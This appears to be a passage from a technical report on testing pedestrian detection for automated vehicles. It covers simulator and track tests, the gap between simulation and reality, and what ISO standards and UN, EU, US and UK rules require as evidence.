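The project also tested the complete system in the simulator, with a moving car. Combining six features, such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and starting point, gives 2,430 possible scenarios. Borg and colleagues chose 25 that together include every pair of feature values at least once. They added 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, then repeated the tests after randomly changing all numerical settings by up to 10%.

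SMIRK never braked for a shape. It began to brake in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, and did so as soon as the radar reported a time to collision of under 4 seconds. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them:

- A woman started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). It hit her at 15.99 metres per second.
- Another woman started 15 metres away, and the car was travelling at 11 metres per second (40 km/h). It hit her at 3.1 metres per second.

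Neither collision counted as a failure, because the test required only that SMIRK begin to brake. Borg and colleagues point to the short starting distances. In the first case, the car could not have stopped in time. The formula that Vassilev and colleagues used gives a stopping distance of about 18 metres on dry asphalt, and the woman would have run more than 6 metres towards the car while it braked.

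But the distance doesn't explain why the car barely slowed down. By the same formula, full braking from the start would have reduced the impact speed to about 5 metres per second in the first case and stopped the car in time in the second. The brakes may have needed time to build up force, or the radar may have reported the pedestrians late. A late radar report would not show up in the results, because Borg and colleagues measured SMIRK's delay from the moment of that report.

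The driving tests also did not reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four randomised copies, and SMIRK braked every time. If the filter had an 8.4% chance of rejecting him at the decisive moment, independently in each test, SMIRK would still pass all eight about half the time (0.916⁸ ≈ 0.50). Twenty-five scenarios can expose a major fault in how the parts work together, but by the rule of three, SMIRK could pass them all even if it failed to brake in more than a tenth of such encounters.

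### How independent was the verification?

The data sets were kept more strictly separate than in many real projects. No pedestrian figure appeared in more than one set, so the detector could not score well on the verification data by memorising individual figures. The people who led the verification worked for a different company from those who built the model.

The training, internal test and verification data all came from the same simulator and scripts, with the same road, light and movements, so a mistake in the scripts or an unrealistic feature of the simulator would have affected all three. Infotiv was also a partner in the same research project, and some of its engineers co-wrote the paper.

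The driving tests were less independent than the image tests. Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios used the man in business clothes, who was in the development data, and nine used figures from the internal test data. The paper's first three authors met and judged that SMIRK had passed two of the tests based on its requirements. One of them worked for Semcon and the other two for RISE, the organisations that had built the model.

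The weakness was exposed more by the new figure than by the new team. The developers would have found the same 2,546 misses if the construction worker had been in their internal test data, and the verifiers would not have found them if he had been in the training data. The 208,884 images cover many positions and movements but only three figures, so the result depended heavily on which three were left for verification.

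This also makes the two sets of results hard to compare. The internal test data contained no children and no one in work clothes, so the rise from 0.31% to 3.2% reflects a change in who was on the road rather than how much developers in general overstate their results.

If the developers corrected the filter, the verifiers would need another unfamiliar figure to test it, but the project has already used all eight in the catalogue. Outsiders could continue the work with their own figures, since the code is public and the images are available as AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset*.

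### A simulated road with almost nothing on it

SMIRK's miss rates can't be applied to a real car. Its detector missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres on the verification data, a far smaller share than the detectors tested on real street images missed. But SMIRK's pedestrians appear alone in front of green fields, on a clear day, and are never hidden behind a parked car.

The false-alarm rates are even less realistic. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes contain only what they put there, and that little varies apart from the clouds. The detector and filter only had to tell people from five geometric shapes, whereas a real road also has bins, posters, statues and bicycles. A filter that had to handle these might need a different threshold, which could make it reject more or fewer pedestrians.

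The simulated radar is also simplified, with the same echo for every pedestrian, whether child or adult, and the echo of a simple sphere for every shape. Borg and colleagues say more realistic echoes might have changed the driving test results. Another simulator might have changed them too, since some of the same researchers had earlier found that very similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in two simulators.

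## How far can simulators and test tracks stand in for the road?

SMIRK's driving tests all ran in one simulator, so they show what the system does on that simulator's version of a country road. Developers of production systems also start with modelled cars and streets, then gradually replace them with real ones. They can repeat the early tests thousands of times at little cost. The later tests are more realistic but slower, and on a public road a failure can injure someone.

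### Five levels of testing

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as a car approaches. Developers can test this encounter in five ways:

| Test | What is real | What is modelled | A failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recording | Sensor data from an earlier drive | Nothing, but the scene can't react to the software | The detector finds the pedestrian too late |
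| Software simulation | The driving software | Sensors, vehicle, street and people | The planner brakes too late or swerves into another car |
| Real vehicle with simulated inputs | The vehicle and its software | Some or all of what the sensors register | A delay in the brakes lengthens the stop |
| Closed track | The vehicle, its sensors and the road surface | The pedestrian (a dummy) and the traffic | Low sun blinds the camera just before the car has to brake |
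| Supervised public road | Everything | What would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over | The car meets a situation that nobody thought to script |

Only the four levels after replay check how the car's actions change what it meets next. Some simulated tests also skip the detector and give the planner a perfect list of objects, so they can reveal that the planner brakes too late but not that the detector misses a pedestrian.

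Tests with the same name can differ in which parts are real. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and recorded whether each of six parts was real: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, its physical motion, and its computer and driving software.

Companies don't always move through the levels in order. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described using several levels, and teams sometimes return to an earlier one when the software or the scenarios change.

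### The same pedestrian in two simulators

Two accurate simulators should give the same result for the same test. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* by running PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

The researchers kept the scene simple, with a straight road, one car, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. They varied only five settings: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. In each simulator, a search program looked for dangerous combinations and produced 400 scenarios. All of them ended in a collision or a near miss, meaning that the car and pedestrian came within 1 metre or half a second of each other. If PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, the researchers counted a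 safety violation.

The totals were almost the same, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when the researchers ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one, many of the results changed:

| Violations found in | Number | Violation in the other simulator too | Pedestrian detected there | No longer a near miss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |

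PeVi also missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC in 38 of the 171 scenarios where it had detected them in PreScan, and the reverse never happened. If Pro-SiVIC were the real world, two thirds of the failures found in PreScan would be spurious, and 22% of the detections there would be falsely reassuring.

Some of the differences came from how the simulators model movement. In 59 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios, the closest distance between car and pedestrian changed by 5 metres or more in PreScan, although the starting conditions were the same. The sensor models differed even more. The simulated sensor's time to collision changed by over 3.5 seconds in 195 scenarios, often because the sensor registered the pedestrian in only one simulator or because the car and pedestrian came close in only one. The pedestrians also looked different: PreScan used a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC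 used a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter.

These differences would have led engineers to look for different faults. In PreScan, most violations happened when the car was going faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. In both simulators, though, PeVi failed in every generated scenario at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators. They argue that if a system's results don't carry over to a second simulator, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to the road. They didn't test PeVi in a real car, so the experiment can't show which simulator better predicted its performance on the road.

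### Combining simulators

An approach called digital siblings runs tests in several simulators and reports a failure only when the simulators agree. Its developers tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, on roads generated in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity. For each type of road, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators, so a network that left its lane in every run in one simulator but in none in the other got a combined score of zero.

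They then compared this score with failures in a third simulator, which models a small radio-controlled car. For one network, the combined score's correlation with those failures was 9% higher than that of the better of the two simulators and 21% higher than that of the worse. For another network, BeamNG alone did better than the combination. The main benefit of combining them was some protection against unknowingly relying on the worse simulator.

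The comparison was with a simulated copy of the model car, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts physical failures. The product also isn't a true failure rate, since a network that fails half the time in both simulators scores only 25%. More importantly, multiplying removes spurious failures but also hides real ones that only one simulator can reproduce, so a team checking for dangerous behaviour has good reason to investigate a failure in either simulator. Agreement between simulators doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because both can leave out the same effect.

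### A model car tested four ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulation with physical driving. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the real world. They tested two kinds of driving software on a small model car, using indoor tracks a few metres across. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and then planned a path.

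Each system had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles in four kinds of test: real driving, pure simulation, a real car with entirely simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which the software draws virtual obstacles into the real car's sensor data. On an easy course, both systems succeeded every time. These are the failures on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room:

| System and course | Real driving | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
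|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator underestimated the camera system's performance on the hard course and overestimated it in the unfamiliar room, so a team couldn't correct simulator results with a fixed safety margin.

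The researchers traced the lidar system's failures to perception by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. With that information, the planner completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulated depth data was too clean to reproduce the real sensor's errors.

They also measured the gap in three parts:

- **Perception.** On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, simulated camera images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Mixed reality has an advantage here because most of each image is real.
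- **Actuation**, meaning how the car responds to commands. In left turns, the real car's turning circle had a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed this error, as one would expect. But its braking distance was 5 centimetres too long, while the simulated car's was only 2 centimetres too short.
- **Behaviour.** On the hard course, the camera system's path in simulation strayed 3.25 metres from its real path, by a measure that compares the two in order from start to finish. In mixed reality the difference was 0.30 metres.

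Mixed reality matched the real failures in every row of the table, but each row has only three to eight runs. The virtual obstacles also lined up less well with real ones farther away. With two obstacles 1.6 metres away, the IoU between the real and virtual boxes was only 0.29. Mixed-reality tests of a full-size car would have to render a pedestrian correctly at 50 metres, which this experiment doesn't test. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulator may have exaggerated the gap, though they expect similar problems in industrial simulators.

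### What practitioners distrust

Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who raised 13 problems that limit testing or their confidence in the results, several of them about simulation. Shadows, reflections and material surfaces are hard to reproduce, which matters much more for testing a detector than for testing a planner.

One engineer also said that a network may behave differently on the vehicle's own computer, which is the problem the last stage of AMLAS addresses. In that case, simulating the original network doesn't test the software that will drive the car.

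Physical tests are also limited because some critical failures are intermittent, and engineers can't reproduce them even under the same conditions. Complete logs can also be hard to get, especially from vehicles in other countries. The interviewees described partial remedies for many of the 13 problems, but no effective general way to reproduce intermittent failures or established way to decide when they had covered enough scenarios. The researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are.

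### How engineers choose scenarios

The simplest method is to vary the settings of a scripted scene, but this quickly produces too many tests. Even PeVi's plain scene has five settings, and trying ten values for each would give 100,000 combinations. Teams therefore test a selection. SMIRK's driving tests, for example, used 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of feature values.

A search program concentrates on the dangerous combinations. The one that tested PeVi ran ten scenarios at a time, kept those in which the car came closest to the pedestrian in space or time, then mixed and slightly altered their settings to make new ones. It repeated this for 150 minutes. Searches find failures quickly, but *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) points out that the failing scenarios may never happen on a real road. One practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues had the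 same concern about critical scenarios generated by optimisation or AI.

Engineers can also reconstruct scenarios from driving logs and crash reports. These scenarios are based on real events, but they include only what someone recorded. They also become less realistic once the car under test behaves differently from the recorded car. If it brakes earlier, the driver behind should react, but a simple replay keeps that driver on the original path.

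### What a pass rate means

None of these methods picks scenarios in proportion to how often they occur. Like overall recall, the failure rate on the road is a weighted sum, $R=\sum_s w_s\,p_s$, where $w_s$ is the share of encounters of type $s$ and $p_s$ is the chance that the car fails in such an encounter.

A pass rate gives every scenario equal weight, regardless of $w_s$. In a hypothetical example, a car passes 190 of 200 scripted scenarios, or 95%, and all ten failures involve a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. If the car fails in every such encounter on the road and in no others, its failure rate is 1 in 100 when these encounters make up 1% of the total, and 1 in 10,000 when they make up 0.01%. The pass rate is 95% in both cases. Adding 800 easy scenarios would raise it to 99% without any change to the car.

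PeVi's violations in 57% of the PreScan scenarios are an extreme case, because the search was looking for failures.

Drawing the settings at random doesn't solve the problem unless their distribution matches real traffic. In one simulated crossing, described below, the pedestrian was equally likely to start walking at any moment between 7 and 15 seconds into the test. This is a convenient way to cover the possibilities, but it isn't an estimate of when people cross.

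A simulator adds an error of its own. If it gives a failure chance of $q_s$ instead of the true $p_s$, the estimate of $R$ is wrong by

$$\sum_s w_s\,(q_s-p_s),$$

even if every $w_s$ is correct. More simulated runs make each $q_s$ more precise but leave this error as it is. A million runs in which rain never scatters the lidar's pulses can't reveal how often heavy rain hides a pedestrian.

### Checking the simulator

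Engineers first validate a simulator in parts. They compare its braking distances and turning circles with measurements from the real car, and its camera and lidar data with recordings. They then validate it as a whole by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track and comparing the results.

Matching each part of a simulator to the real world isn't enough, because the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that better image quality may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car only just stops. Yet only 61 of the 235 studies in their review measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Of the 179 studies that proposed a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, 15 did not properly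 test whether it worked.

The overall rate of agreement between simulator and track can also mislead. Suppose engineers run 100 scenarios in both. The car passes 90 in both, fails 2 in both, and passes the other 8 in the simulator but fails them on the track. The results agree in 92% of cases, but the simulator caught only 2 of the 10 track failures. The review therefore recommends publishing the count for each of the four combinations of pass and fail.

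Showing that false passes are rare takes many physical runs. By the rule of three, a team that wants to show that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would fail on the track has to repeat about 300 randomly chosen passes there without a failure. These runs have to be separate from the ones used to adjust the simulator, for the same reason that developers keep test images out of training. The result covers only the conditions compared, so a simulator that matches the track on dry asphalt may still be inaccurate in rain.

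Outsiders may find such checks hard to repeat. EU rules on driverless vehicles call for an assessment of how credible the simulation tools are, but existing methods rely largely on self-reported information, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026). The problem is worse when a supplier provides the model and can't share the test data behind it.

### Confirming failures on a track

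An inaccurate simulator can still be very useful for deciding what to test physically. If a car hits a dummy on a track, the failure is real even if the simulation used to choose the test was crude.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a full-size automated car in simulation and at a test site in California. They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site from lidar scans and photographs. In the simulated scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they waited. They then repeated some of the safe cases and some of the unsafe ones at the site, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

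Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, compared with 6.7% of the runs based on safe simulations. Runs based on unsafe simulations were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe. With only eight such runs, the 95% interval for the 62.5% figure is roughly 24% to 91%, even if the runs are independent. Still, the simulator clearly helped the team use its track time well.

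The simulator's passes are much weaker evidence. Suppose a team simulates 10,000 scenarios, finds 100 failures and takes only those to the track. If 6.7% of the 9,900 passes would be unsafe on the track, the team has missed about 660 dangerous scenarios. The true share could be quite different, because the 6.7% comes from safe cases that Fremont and colleagues selected by hand from a single scenario. A team can estimate its own share only by repeating some of the passes on the track.

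A track run also confirms a failure only under conditions the track can provide. In this experiment, the dummy crossed in a straight line at 1 metre per second, and the site limited cars to less than 30 miles per hour.

Engineers can also check a simulated failure by looking for the same situation in recordings from real roads. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, describe the scenario in a formal language and use a program to find every matching piece of labelled data. Engineers can then run the software on the matching sensor data to see whether it fails again. This can show that a failure came from unrealistic simulated images, without more driving. Like any replay, it works best for perception errors, and it can't check a scenario that nobody has recorded.

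## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for beyond one dataset?

Recordings, simulators, test tracks and public roads each reveal some failures but not others. Safety standards and vehicle regulations therefore require developers to combine several kinds of evidence. These standards and regulations set few pass marks for perception, so the strength of the evidence depends largely on the targets developers choose and on who checks them.

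### Four standards

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whom its perception component missed. Four standards deal with different reasons for the miss:

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A loose connector cuts off the camera |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, and foreseeable misuse | Low sun washes out the pedestrian in the camera image |
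| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI parts of a vehicle, for both kinds of cause | The training data contained almost no wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | The whole safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | The developer assumed that wheelchair users never cross on the chosen routes, and nobody questioned it |

Most perception errors fall under ISO 21448, because a detector that misses someone usually has no broken part. Engineers call this standard SOTIF, after its title, *Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both older standards to AI. According to the introduction in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

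UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists the topics the safety case must cover but sets no maximum miss rate or fixed road test. The assessor can work for the developer if the company keeps the role independent enough, much as a separate department can meet the top grade of independence in ISO 26262. Developers also have to track measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case stops being true. For example, if they claim that the tracker confirms 99.9% of pedestrians by 40 metres, they need a way to check this in service.

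### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the system behaves dangerously in them and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to shrink both groups of dangerous scenarios, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

For known hazards, engineers list the conditions that trigger a weakness, such as low sun, and test the system in them. They then improve the system or restrict its use, for instance by switching it off when the sun is low and straight ahead, and test again. They can accept a known hazard if it is rare enough, as BMW's engineers did with a falling tree.

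Engineers can't write a test for a hazard they don't know about, so they look for unknown hazards by driving varied routes, randomising simulations and studying records from customers' cars. Finding one adds it to the list of known hazards, but the car is no safer until engineers address it.

The Good–Turing formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much is still unknown. If $f_1$ kinds of failure have occurred exactly once in $n$ kilometres, failures of kinds not yet seen should occur at a rate of about

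$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose test cars drive 100,000 kilometres and have 40 dangerous perception failures of 25 kinds, 18 of which occurred only once. Even if the engineers fix all 25 kinds, they should expect about 18 failures of new kinds in the next 100,000 kilometres. If 30 kinds have occurred only once after a million kilometres, they should expect about 3 failures of new kinds per 100,000 kilometres. The estimate holds only for driving like that in the test and for failures that someone noticed.

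### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a contract or regulation obliges them to. As in other ISO documents, the word "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims conformity, and most of the rest is guidance. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a free guide from the British Standards Institution (BSI), lists many of the requirements:

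| Topic | Required | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset life cycle | Plan how to gather, create, analyse, check, manage and maintain the data | How many images to collect, and where |
| Dataset safety analysis | Find gaps in the data, their causes and the safety requirements they could break | Which method of analysis to use |
| Tests | Test AI components alone where possible, then the integrated AI system, with pass criteria for every component test | The pass mark |
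| Safety validation | Confirm that the safety requirements hold once the AI system is part of the larger system | The mix of virtual and physical tests |
| After release | Set requirements that support safety in operation, and update the dataset plan when gaps appear | How much field data to collect |

A dataset safety analysis starts with a dangerous error, such as missing a wheelchair user, and works back to its causes in the data. Engineers might find that the recording cars rarely passed hospitals, and that the labelling instructions put wheelchairs in the class "other", which counting images would not reveal. They then have to write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce both problems, such as new recording routes and a corrected instruction, and link them to the relevant safety requirement.

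Testing the detector and the integrated system separately matters because the surrounding software can change the result. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing step rejects images that are too dark or too noisy. If it rejects 4% of the frames that show a stop sign, and the detector finds the sign in 97% of the rest (invented figures), the AI system finds it in only 0.96 × 0.97, or about 93%, of frames. The detector would pass a 95% requirement when tested alone, but the system would fail it. Developers must also identify how the car's computer differs from those used in development and evaluate whether the differences could affect safety.

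Engineers then validate the safety of the larger system. For a stop-sign detector, they would check whether the car recognises signs early enough to stop comfortably, which depends on its speed, brakes and planner as well as the detector.

ISO/PAS 8800's guidance for the period after release covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk they reveal, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model. Many companies already have a process for part of this. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which software flags likely errors in service, annotators relabel those scenes, and developers retrain and re-release the model. The specification also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, which retraining alone doesn't accomplish.

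The specification deliberately leaves out numbers. ISO says AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for anyone to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. The specification's list of typical performance measures is in an annex that is for information only, so a developer can conform without using any of them.

### German signs for a British car

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the same stop-sign detector that illustrates AMLAS. The car is British, but the dataset consists of about 52,000 German images covering 43 classes of sign. The developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. They start from a network built for an autonomous truck, train many candidate models, and keep those with an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

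Before training, they check the data against five requirements:

| Requirement | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them | Accept them, because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| Every sign exists on UK roads | Some are found only in Germany | Remove those signs |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | People draw the boxes and make mistakes | Train the annotators and check a random sample |
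| Every UK sign has the same number of samples | Too few wildlife warnings, too many speed limits | Merge the wildlife signs into one class and drop some speed limits |
| The samples cover each possible combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Too little heavy rain | Add synthetic images |

An internal test would have missed most of these problems, because the test images come from the same German roads and camera as the training images. The checks reveal the problems before anyone trains a model, but some of the responses to them are much stronger than others.

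Removing German signs doesn't add the missing British ones, and UK regulations define far more than 43 signs. The check also keeps signs that look the same in both countries but mean different things, such as speed limits, so the software that uses the detector's output has to know which country the car is in. None of the five requirements mentions that signs usually stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain. A detector that has learned where to expect a stop sign could do worse in Britain. Stop signs look alike in the two countries, so they are one of the easier classes to transfer.

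Similar specifications are weak evidence that two cameras are interchangeable. The team could test this directly by mounting both cameras on one car, driving past a few hundred signs and comparing the detector's results.

The team has 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class on average, which is too few to cover every combination of conditions. Excluding glare in the dark, the six conditions have 1,296 combinations, so some would be missing even if every stop-sign image showed a different one. Heavy rain therefore can't be the only gap. The team uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and its verification data also include altered images. If the same tools produce both the training and verification images, the detector may learn to handle the tools' version of rain and then pass a test on the same version.

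A dataset can also meet the five requirements with frames of the same physical sign in both the training and internal test data. Hawkins doesn't name the dataset, but its numbers match those of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection that typically contains 30 frames of each physical sign. If the team drew its 20% for the internal test at random from such data, nearly every sign would have frames in both sets.

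### What the verification step adds

The independent verifiers add images of the extremes of each condition and of combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog in low light with a partly hidden sign. They also increase artificial haze step by step, and the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report to the vehicle's engineers when the AI meets its requirements in only part of its intended conditions, a limit that an overall score doesn't show. The engineers can then add another sensor or stop the system from driving in fog too thick for the AI to meet its requirements.

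To use the limit, they have to convert it into visibility on the road. Suppose a setting of 0.5 means that haze makes up half of what the camera records at each point. If $V$ is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, a common definition of visibility, the share of haze over a sign at distance $d$ is

$$h=1-0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a sign 80 metres away has a haze share of 0.91, far above the tested limit of 0.5. The share falls to 0.5 only when the car is within 23 metres of the sign, which is less than the 26 metres or so it needs to stop from 30 miles per hour, even on dry asphalt. Visibility must be at least about 350 metres for the whole 80-metre range in the safety requirement to stay within the limit.

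The verification is also supposed to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. That would require measuring how well people do on the same images, and the example includes no such measurement.

Hawkins's argument linking the mAP requirement to the 1.2-metre limit on position errors has a further weakness. He proposes showing that any box too inaccurate for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, but this only shows that the requirement isn't too strict. To show that it is strict enough, engineers have to prove the reverse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out also counts as an error in the mAP. Otherwise a detector could meet the mAP requirement and still put stop signs on the wrong road.

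### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its global rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes, under two international agreements with different members. The rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including systems that may ask a driver to take over when they leave that domain. They don't cover driver assistance, which includes emergency braking systems like SMIRK.

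One vote concerned a UN Regulation, not yet in force, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the member countries on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The agreement has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would block the regulation. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

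The other vote created a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. This version is a template that each country decides whether and how to put into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, and approvals in one country don't count in another.

Under both versions, manufacturers have to provide several kinds of evidence, each of which could reveal a different problem with pedestrian detection:

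| Evidence | What the authority examines | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | The company's processes, from development to service | Nobody controls how engineers split the test data |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and supporting evidence | The claim about night driving relies on daytime tests |
| Simulation, track and road tests | The results, and whether the test methods are credible | The car brakes too late for pedestrians in rain |
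| Monitoring in service | Reports of serious events | Cars keep having close calls on a type of street that no test included |

Manufacturers have to show that their system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but the rules contain no fixed set of tests for proving it. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports on the *Automated Driving Systems* page (2026) of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence doesn't convince them, according to Sidley's summary of the draft technical regulation.

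Much will depend on a guidance document meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. A UN working party was still reviewing a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but cautioned that they are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

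### The EU's thresholds

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. Authorities assess the traffic scenarios, the safety concept, the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, the credibility of simulations, and the in-service reporting system. They must verify the manufacturer's safety argument through spot checks and tests, and may test any performance requirement themselves. The regulation lists missed detections as a cause of risk even without a malfunction, in line with ISO 21448. It also requires manufacturers to report the uncertainty of their test results.

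For pedestrians who cross in front of the car in towns and on country roads, it sets two limits:

- At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h.
- If something hides the pedestrian at first, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

A further rule applies to road users who suddenly enter the car's lane, including pedestrians who step off the kerb. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above a minimum. The regulation's published values follow from

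$$t_{\min}=\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the braking rate (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), $\rho$ the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and $\tau$ the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres.

A perception team can use these numbers to work out what the detector has to do. The rule applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane. A camera that takes 10 frames a second records about seven frames in that time, and one in the 0.1 seconds for starting to brake. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the last five frames before they enter the lane, the tracker has only two detections to use.

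A footnote suggests an overall safety target of one death in 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different one. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to do that, so manufacturers need other evidence of safety at approval.

Driverless vehicles in the EU have so far come to market under a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. It adds driving tests in which, for example, an object lies behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The test object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer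 specifies its size. A manufacturer whose system misses crawling toddlers could in principle declare a larger object and pass. But the car still has to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios.

Vehicles must also keep records in service. The 2022 regulation lists 17 events that trigger an entry, such as emergency braking, a detected collision or a system failure. A missed pedestrian isn't among them, because the system can't record a pedestrian it didn't detect.

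### The United States and Britain

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. According to Inside Global Tech, there was no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in May 2026. The UN vote in June did not create one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation in January. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and has to give its reasons in writing if it finds it can't. An American company may still prepare a safety case voluntarily or to sell abroad.

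Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising vehicles and licensing their operators, and uses the "careful and competent" driver as its benchmark. In July 2026, secondary legislation and guidance on approval, authorisation, licensing and monitoring were still to come, according to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*. Gardner, a lawyer at Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval, with Britain adding its own rules on authorisation and use.

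### Should there be more pass marks?

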